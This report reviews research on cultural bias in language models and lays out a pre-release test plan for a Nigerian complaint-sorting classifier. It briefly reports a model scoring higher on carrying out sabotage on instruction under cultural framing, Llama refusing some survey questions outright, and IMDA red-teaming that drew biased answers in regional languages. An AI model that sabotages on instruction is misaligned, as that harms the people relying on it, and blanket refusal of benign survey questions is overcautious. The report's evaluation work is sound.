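Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave the ten questions to five OpenAI models in English. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", varied the wording of that instruction, and compared each model's average position with those of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models' answers leaned towards self-expression and most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

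A large distance from Jordanian views isn't enough to show bias, because the true average of humanity could also be far from them. Closeness to Finnish views is better evidence, since the average person doesn't hold them. This lean in values is separate from chat models' tendency to pick Japan when choosing a place.

The researchers then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country.

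| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that got closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Naming the country in the prompt cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but raised it from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. A team that adds a country to its prompt therefore has to check the result for that country.

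### The 2026 replication

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the experiment with twelve models and measured how much the models' answers varied for reasons unrelated to culture. They asked each question with 30 versions of the "average human being" instruction, ten neutral, ten friendly and ten combative. The friendly prompts used phrases such as "We'd love to hear what you think", and the combative ones demanded a direct answer. They also repeated one neutral prompt ten times to measure random variation.

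For model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated the noise-to-signal ratio

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers over the ten repeats, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the same over the 30 prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. When GPT-4o rated how justifiable abortion is, from 1 to 10, its answers had a standard deviation of 1.03 over the repeats and 0.98 over the prompts. The models' averages had a standard deviation of 1.46, so the ratio is $(1.03 + 0.98)/1.46 \approx 1.38$.

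Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because of refusals. Of the other 117 pairs, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, including 14 above 2. The median was 0.87. The highest ratio was 5.56, for the Arabic-focused model AceGPT on abortion.

The table gives each model's position under the neutral prompts and the number of questions on which its ratio exceeded 1.

| Model | Self-expression (x) | Secular values (y) | Ratio above 1 |
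|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
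| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| AceGPT 7B | none | none | 4 of 9 |

The count of 49 depends partly on the formula used to combine the two sources of noise. If they are independent, the usual formula is the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total than adding them. This lowers GPT-4o's ratio on abortion to 0.97. Across all the published figures, it leaves about 37 pairs above 1, which is still almost a third. Claude's ratios are probably too low because the researchers recorded no random variation for it.

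Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in Tao and colleagues' study. This was the largest shift, and the smallest was 0.11, for Qwen2.5 3B. On average, friendly and combative prompts both moved the models further towards self-expression and secular values. Averaging over many prompts reduces random noise, but the result still depends on which tones the researcher includes.

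### What a high ratio means

The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, not the gap between models and people. Suppose twelve models rate the acceptability of divorce at about 8 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between models and 0.5 within each model's answers. The ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. If people in some country average 2, every model is about six points away from them. The high ratio means that one answer can't reliably tell the models apart, but it doesn't cast doubt on the six-point gap.

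The replication therefore supports the finding of a shared lean toward self-expression values. All ten models with a position on the map were on that side, including four from China. They differed far more on the vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular values. Four models were on the traditional side, and the two smallest Qwen models were too secular to fit on the researchers' plot, so "Western" describes these models less well than it describes GPT-4o.

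A low ratio doesn't guarantee stable answers either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of 0.57 on the question about homosexuality, yet 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer. The ratio was low because the models' averages differed so much on that question.

Refusals left two models without a position. Llama refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT refused the one on national pride. These questions help distinguish cultures, but safety training makes models more likely to refuse them. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers worded one question to be about "the role of God" so that AceGPT would not refuse it. When they restored the survey's own wording, that question's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

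Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the Western lean more to the questionnaire than to the training text. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because they asked the same ten questions in English throughout. Asking the Chinese models in Chinese would be a better test.

### Changing the format of the questions

Other formatting choices can matter as much as tone. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with data from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

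They also tested the models on a simulated hiring decision. GPT-4o rewrote 600 cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the two versions against each other. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the average preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. A company that tests its hiring screen without reasoning and then turns on reasoning could release a system with quite different preferences from the one it tested.

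Leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent bias. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose whose lives to save, it favoured some countries over others. When "no preference" was an option, it chose that every time. The forced choices may still be informative, since a real system may have to rank people. But a system that can give two people equal scores needs a test that allows ties.

Their results on naming a country look worse than those of Tao and colleagues. Even with a prompt optimised on people's real answers, the models' answers were 1.94 times as far from people's as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. The two findings are compatible, because a prompt can bring a model closer to Jordanian opinion and still leave it further from that opinion than the average Indonesian is. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that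 when models answered for different countries, their results clustered near the middle of the scale, while real countries were much further apart.

### Results for newer models

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, and compared their results with those of six countries. Five models, including those three, were closest to the United States. France was the only other Western country in the comparison, so this doesn't show that the models are closer to the United States than to, say, the Netherlands. When told to answer as French people, all eight models were still closer to the United States than to France.

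GPT-4's results vary greatly with the choice of survey. Tao and colleagues found it closest to Australia, whereas Luther and Brown found it closest to Iran and poorly matched with the United States. Luther and Brown's six countries did not include Australia, and the two surveys measure different things, but a team's impression of GPT-4 would still depend heavily on which study it read.

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its values. The two DeepSeek models were further from China than from any other country in the comparison. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B with survey answers from the United States, Poland and China. The worst match was between Qwen and Chinese respondents. Fine-tuning Bielik on the groups it matched worst reduced its overall error by 17%,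 but the group it matched worst changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

Two 2026 studies test newer models and measure how they respond to users rather than where they fall on value surveys. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) adds "I am from ..." to a conversation and counts how often a model's answer changes. If mentioning China rarely changes the answer, the model's default is already close to what it would tell a Chinese user. By this measure, China was the closest culture for a Qwen model and the furthest for Gemini 3.1, although the results for individual countries are imprecise.

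*CuBEs* (2026) measures behaviours such as political bias in different cultural settings. Grok 4.3's scores moved by 4.1 points on average as the setting changed. The Chinese model Kimi K2 scored 4.67 for carrying out sabotage on instruction when the test specified no culture, but averaged 8.31 when the test specified one. A safety test with no cultural setting can therefore miss much of a problem. These studies don't cover the newest flagship models of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to them.

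### Translated exam questions

Knowledge tests have right answers, unlike value surveys, but a test available in many languages can still be about one country. MMLU, a widely used set of English exam questions in 57 subjects, exists in dozens of translations. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had people check 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject, and found that 792 (28%) required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that depended on one culture, 86.5% depended on Western culture and 1.1% on African culture. Of those that depended on one region, 84.9% depended on North America or Europe.

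A model can improve its score in Hausa by learning more American history. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) objects to translated tests on the same grounds, because they check whether a model can follow Western ideas in an African language.

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all the annotated questions, then on the culture-dependent questions and the others separately. On average across languages, 5.7 ranks differed from the overall ranking when only the culture-dependent questions were used, and 3.4 when only the others were. They conclude that cultural content distorts rankings, but some of the difference would arise even if it didn't. The other questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking is bound to resemble the overall one, and chance has more effect on a ranking based on only the 792 culture-dependent questions. The count of Western questions is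 stronger evidence than the changes in rank.

### Questions about daily life

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked local people for both questions and answers instead of using translated exams. They wrote 500 question templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and collected answers from five people in each of 16 countries or regions. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of the local answers. The table gives the tested models' average score in the local language.

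| Place | Average score |
|---|---|
| United States | 79% |
| Spain | 69% |
| Iran | 51% |
| North Korea | 42% |
| Northern Nigeria (in Hausa) | 21% |
| Ethiopia (in Amharic) | 12% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. For places with little text in the local language, models did better when asked in English, so part of the gap comes from weak Hausa or Amharic rather than missing knowledge. The questions may also suit some places less well. People in northern Nigeria gave more "I don't know" answers than people anywhere else, nearly two per question. Asking every question in both English and the local language helps a team work out whether its model lacks the knowledge or can't use it in the local language.

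*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, keeping only those on which at least four of five local people agreed. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% when choosing among four options, close to the human score of 92.4%. It scored 61.4% on a harder version, which presents each option separately as true or false and gives credit only if the model judges all four correctly.

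Part of the drop comes from the scoring. If a model judges each option correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all four right with probability $p^4$. A score of 61.4% then corresponds to $p \approx 0.885$, which suggests a much smaller gap in knowledge. The human score is also hard to compare with the model's, because people saw all four options together.

But guessing from the country's name raises scores on the easy version. A program that ignored the question and picked the option whose embedding was most similar to the country's name scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for random choice. For China, it would choose chopsticks whatever the question was. On the hard version, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on questions with several, so they may know a culture's best-known custom but reject its other ones.

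A test's labels can also measure something other than what their names suggest. In NormAd, a model judges whether behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country, and can answer "neutral". *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) found that this label depends on whether a cultural norm is relevant to the story, not on whether the norm is ambiguous.

### Names and wording that look like cultural understanding

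A model can make a story in Chinese seem more Chinese than one in English by changing the names, for example from Ms. Brown to Grandma Li. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this difference depends on such cues. They collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, all about people in 18 occupations. From the stories and news reports, they extracted 4,562 cultural markers, such as foods, festivals, places and names.

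They then trained a classifier to guess which language each marker came from. Chance accuracy would be 33.3%.

| Version of the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names masked | 55.8% |

The first result is unsurprising because Chinese characters are easy to recognise. After translation and masking, only about a third of the advantage over chance remained. A researcher who looked only at the original text would have greatly overestimated how culturally distinct the content was.

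The remaining third doesn't measure understanding, though. The masking replaced the names of events and works of art as well as people, so it could have removed real cultural content, such as a festival. A story can also mention the right festival but get its customs wrong. Only 6.6% of the texts contained any markers that met the researchers' criteria. All three languages also have plenty of training text, so the figures may not hold for a language with less, such as Hausa.

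Feng and colleagues also used a language model to rate how relevant each marker was to the three cultural contexts. It rated the context of the source language highest, but its agreement with human raters was low (a weighted kappa of 0.28). A team that uses one chat model to judge another's cultural understanding should first compare some of the judging model's ratings with ratings from local people.

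Removing names also hides gender better in some languages than in others. After the researchers deleted names and explicitly gendered words, a classifier could still identify the main character's gender almost perfectly in French stories, probably from grammatical agreement, but did much worse in English and Chinese.

### Using these tests for a decision system

None of these studies shows that a model's position on the values map predicts its decisions about people. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that survey answers predict behaviour even in everyday conversations. Sorting complaints doesn't involve questions about the importance of God, and a model whose survey answers resemble those of Finns might sort Jordanian complaints perfectly well. A team shouldn't choose between two models because one is half a unit closer to its country on the map, especially since a different prompt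 could reverse the order.

Values matter more when a decision depends on them, such as when a moderator has to judge whether a joke about religion is indecent. The team can test those values directly with a representative sample labelled by local people, if it uses the same prompt and answer format as the released system.

Knowledge questions are easier to adapt to a particular system. A team in Lagos could take fifty local expressions from past complaints and ask the model, in English, Pidgin and Yoruba, what each one means. If the model explains an expression wrongly, the system may misfile complaints that contain it. A correct explanation is weaker evidence, because models that recognise a cultural context often fail to use it when they respond. The team therefore still has to test the finished system.

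## A test plan before release

In May 2026 Nigeria's government launched GovGuide, an assistant meant to help people use public services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026). Software that sorts citizens' complaints would be a natural next step.

Suppose a federal utilities office receives 2,000 text messages a week, 60% in English, 25% in Pidgin and 15% in Hausa. It wants a fine-tuned XLM-R classifier to send each message to the electricity, water, roads or waste team, and to mark emergencies such as a fallen power line. Clerks do this now and send about 15% of the messages in each language to the wrong team.

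The table lists the steps in order. The hours are rough estimates that assume one person can label 60 messages an hour.

| Step | Hours | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Map users and harms | 40 | Nobody has the job of correcting misdirected complaints |
| Set release limits | 8 | Managers can't agree on how many errors to accept |
| Check token splitting | 4 | Ordinary messages lose part of their text |
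| Label a local sample | 75 | The error rate in a language may exceed the limit |
| Run swap tests | 40 | A name or phrase may change the result by more than the limit |
| Have local people look for failures | 90 | The classifier repeatedly misses a kind of emergency |
| Monitor after release | 10 a month | The error rate rises above the limit |

The cheapest technical check comes early so that, if the model fails it, the office doesn't have to pay for the later tests. The random sample comes before the swap tests because it supplies real messages for them.

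### Users, harms and limits

The team starts by reading old messages and talking to the clerks, the repair crews and people who have complained. For each kind of error, it writes down who would be harmed and how badly. A water complaint that reaches the roads crew may leave a street without water for a few more days, while a missed report of a fallen power line could lead to a death. Old messages leave out people who gave up complaining or can't write, so the team should also interview people in places like markets and clinics.

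The managers then decide how many errors they will accept. The clerks get 15% of messages wrong, and the managers want evidence that the classifier does better in each language, so the whole 95% confidence interval for its error rate must be below 15%. They have to set this limit before the tests, because if the Hausa error rate turns out to be 18% a week before the launch, they will be tempted to raise the limit to 20%.

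The EU's AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk systems. *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires developers to test these systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but lets them choose the numbers.

Emergencies need a separate limit because they are rare and missing one does much more harm. If they make up one message in 200, a random sample of 600 will contain about three. The team therefore collects 100 past emergency reports in each language from the repair crews' records and stops the release if the classifier misses any. Even if it catches all 100, the true miss rate could be about 3%, and the records omit emergencies that the clerks overlooked. The office should keep an emergency phone line open whatever the test shows.

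### Token splitting and the local sample

The team runs a few hundred old messages through the tokenizer and looks for unknown tokens and messages that exceed the classifier's maximum length. Standard Hausa uses the letters ɓ, ɗ and ƙ, which people often replace with b, d and k on a phone, so the check should cover both spellings. If ordinary messages lose part of their text, the team needs a different base model before paying for labelling.

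Clean tokenization doesn't show that a model will interpret a word correctly. *Wuta* is Hausa for fire, but people also use it for electricity, and they say *babu wuta* to report a power cut. A classifier could mark that message as an emergency even if the tokenizer keeps *wuta* whole.

The random sample shows how often such errors happen. The team draws 600 messages in each language, spread over a year so that they include the rainy season, when roads flood. Two people who speak the language label each message separately, and a third settles their disagreements. This takes about 65 hours, plus ten to write the instructions and train the labellers. The results below are invented.

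| Language | Sent to the wrong team | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48 of 600 (8%) | 5.8% to 10.2% | release |
| Pidgin | 66 of 600 (11%) | 8.5% to 13.5% | release |
| Hausa | 108 of 600 (18%) | 14.9% to 21.1% | clerks keep sorting |

The Hausa classifier would have passed a single limit on the overall error rate, because the error rate across all the office's messages is only about 10%.

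The office can release the classifier for English and Pidgin while clerks keep sorting Hausa messages. Hausa speakers may wait longer than everyone else, so the office should set a maximum waiting time. The software also has to recognise which messages are in Hausa, and many people mix Hausa and English in one sentence. Clerks should sort these mixed messages until the team has tested the classifier on them.

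If the developers add Hausa training examples and test the classifier again, they need a new sample of messages. A classifier adjusted to fix the errors found in the first sample will look better on those messages than on new ones.

### Swap tests

The testers take 200 real complaints and write a second version of each. In half the pairs, only the name at the end changes, for example from Abdullahi to Chukwuemeka. In the other half, only the wording changes, for example from standard English to Pidgin. For each kind of pair, the testers compare the probabilities that the classifier gives to the correct team in the two versions, then use an equivalence test to check whether the average difference is below a limit, such as three percentage points. They spend most of the 40 hours writing pairs that sound natural.

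The pairs will still miss some local phrases, since staff in Kano may not know how people in Port Harcourt report a burst pipe in Pidgin.

### Local people looking for failures

Red teaming means having people use a system to look for its failures. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes one such exercise across nine Asian countries in late 2024. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology, worked with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence to bring 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology to Singapore. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

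The participants tested four chat models (Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and SEA-LION) without knowing which was which, in English and in a language of their own country. They wrote requests an ordinary user might make and avoided hacking tricks. When an answer seemed biased, they flagged it, and annotators decided whether to accept the flag. An accepted flag earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three.

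The table gives the results from the half-day event in Singapore.

| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 829 | 1,380 |
| Flags accepted | 408 | 927 |
| Share accepted | 49% | 67% |
| Share accepted, gender | 47% | 70% |
| Share accepted, race, religion and ethnicity | 56% | 64% |
| Share accepted, country-specific issues such as caste | 44% | 77% |

These figures are poor evidence that the models' safeguards are weaker in regional languages, though IMDA takes them as an indication of it. The percentages are shares of the flagged answers, so they don't show how often the models gave biased ones. The two columns also had different judges, with IMDA's staff judging the English answers and a native speaker from each country judging the rest. IMDA also reports that 86% of the successful attempts took a single prompt, but the points system rewarded short attempts.

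The exercise does show that people who know a culture can find many biased answers in a few hours with ordinary requests. The online participants had similar success, with annotators accepting 1,887 of their 3,104 flags.

The participants' culture matters because they can recognise stereotypes that a tester from elsewhere might miss. One Singaporean asked for a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and let the model choose the names. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean reader recognises these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names, matched to local stereotypes about each group's vices.

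It also matters that testers know the local language well. The Thai participants gave a model a false meaning for an idiom that made it an insult to older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom often describes someone clever or experienced, and only a tester who knew that would have noticed the mistake.

The participants also changed which biases the exercise looked for. IMDA had started with the categories in an American benchmark. The Indian experts asked to add caste, and the Vietnamese experts pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam is often against the young.

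For the complaints office, twelve people might be enough, four for each language, from different regions and age groups. Each spends half a day writing complaints they might send in real life and checking where the classifier routes them. One might write "wire don fall for road" (a cable has fallen on the road) and find that the message goes to the roads team with no emergency mark. If reworded versions fail too, the developers must fix the problem before release.

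The participants' time comes to 48 hours, and recruiting them and reviewing their findings takes most of the rest. Each finding should be reviewed by someone other than the person who reported it, since the annotators in Singapore rejected about four flags in ten. The team can turn the confirmed failures into new swap tests, but it can't calculate an error rate from them, because the participants were looking for failures. Twelve people will also miss a great deal, and IMDA warns that its own small groups of experts may not represent the variety within each country.

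In the second round of Singapore's red teaming challenge, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in AI applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). The round therefore doesn't show whether cultural bias has declined since 2024. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the weaknesses it found were more pronounced in regional languages than in English. An IMDA official told GovInsider that safeguards can fail when users switch scripts or use local slang.

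### Monitoring after release

Every month, two people label 100 randomly chosen new messages in each language. The office can include Hausa by running the classifier in the background while the clerks make the decisions.

The office can't rely on the public to report errors. Suppose it had released the classifier for all three languages, and one in five Pidgin writers but only one in twenty Hausa writers complained when a message was misrouted. At the error rates in the sample, 2.2% of Pidgin messages and 0.9% of Hausa ones would lead to complaints, and the office might wrongly conclude that the system worked better in Hausa.

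A classifier can also get worse because people start writing about new things. In 2024 Nigeria introduced a higher electricity tariff for "Band A" customers, who are supposed to get at least 20 hours of power a day. A classifier trained only on older messages would have had no examples of complaints about Band A.

If the error rate in a language exceeds 15% over three months, the clerks should go back to handling that language themselves, even if chance could explain the excess. This will cause some false alarms, but waiting for more data would leave the public to deal with the errors in the meantime, and the clerks already know the work.

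A hundred messages a month are too few to reveal a sudden failure quickly. This is a particular problem with a prompted chat model, which its provider may change overnight. The contract should require advance notice of any change so that the team can rerun its tests. allAfrica argues more broadly that Nigeria's contracts with AI suppliers should let the government inspect their systems.

### Official requirements in December 2026

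The EU's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring a local sample. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must be "sufficiently representative" and must reflect the place and setting of use as far as the system's purpose requires. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* adds an incentive to train and test a system on data from the setting where it will be used. The law should presume that developers who do this have met the relevant part of the data requirement. This presumption concerns the choice of data, so the Hausa classifier could qualify for it and still misdirect 18% of messages.

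These duties don't apply yet. Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explain. Cuatrecasas also lists access to essential services among these uses, though it is unclear whether sorting complaints would count. The amendments also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. A team needs such data to compare error rates by religion or ethnicity. The Act wouldn't normally cover an office that serves only people in Nigeria, but the office can still use it as a checklist.

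India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre introduced TEC 57050:2023, a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems (OpenGov Asia). When the government consulted on the idea in 2022, it planned to make the assessment voluntary (Digital Policy Alert). The standard initially covered data in tables, so its original form is a poor fit for a complaint sorter. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) proposed extending it to free text, images and generative AI.

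The procedure is still useful. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents a tool based on the standard. The tool uses a survey to estimate a system's risk, sets thresholds to suit the context and calculates measures of fairness.

In Southeast Asia, IMDA's report recommends that policymakers create test data for particular regions and that developers state how well their models handle each language. These recommendations have no legal force.

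Nigeria had no binding law specifically about AI in June 2026, according to an opinion article, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). A bill with rules on AI was in its third reading in July. It would divide AI systems into four or five categories with different requirements, and the senator responsible expected it to become law within weeks, according to THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). The office would have to check the bill's status before release and would also need clearance for the project from NITDA, the national IT regulator.

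Section 37 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act already gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception applies, they can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Misdirecting a complaint may or may not have a significant enough effect for Section 37 to apply.

Organisations can also fail to carry out human review properly. Nigeria's data protection commission reported for 2024 that many organisations seem to disregard the requirement, a practice it called "quite notorious in credit scoring". The office can check its own review by counting how often clerks correct the classifier. If the classifier gets 11% of Pidgin messages wrong and the clerks change its choice on only 1% of Pidgin messages, they are approving most of its errors.

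### A smaller set of tests

Small teams may not have time for the whole plan, which takes about 257 hours before release. The clerks need about 33 hours to sort one week's messages, so the tests take as long as about eight weeks of sorting. An office of this size could recover that time within a few months, but a charity that receives 50 messages a week could not. Even IMDA, with nine partner institutes, found annotation the hardest part of its project.

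A team with one week could do the following.

| Test | Hours |
|---|---|
| Check the tokenizer | 4 |
| Label 200 random messages in each language, with a second person checking a quarter | 12.5 |
| Write and run 50 swap pairs | 10 |
| Have one outside speaker of each language look for failures for half a day | 12 |

If the team can run only one of these tests, it should label the random messages, because only that test measures how often the classifier will fail in use.

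The smaller sample makes the test harder to pass. With 22 errors in 200 Pidgin messages, the interval reaches 15.3% and the classifier fails, although the same 11% error rate passed with 600 messages. A team that tests fewer messages therefore needs a more accurate classifier, and it shouldn't relax the limit to compensate. The team can also learn almost nothing from 200 messages about emergencies or about differences between groups who write in the same language. With fifty swap pairs, it can detect only a large penalty for certain names.

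The team can make up for some of this by giving the classifier less to decide. If it only suggests which team should handle a message, and a clerk reads every message the same day, the clerk can catch many of the errors before they cause a long delay. The clerks' corrections also provide labelled examples for later training. People tend to accept suggestions they are shown, though, so the clerks should get a random share of the messages without one.
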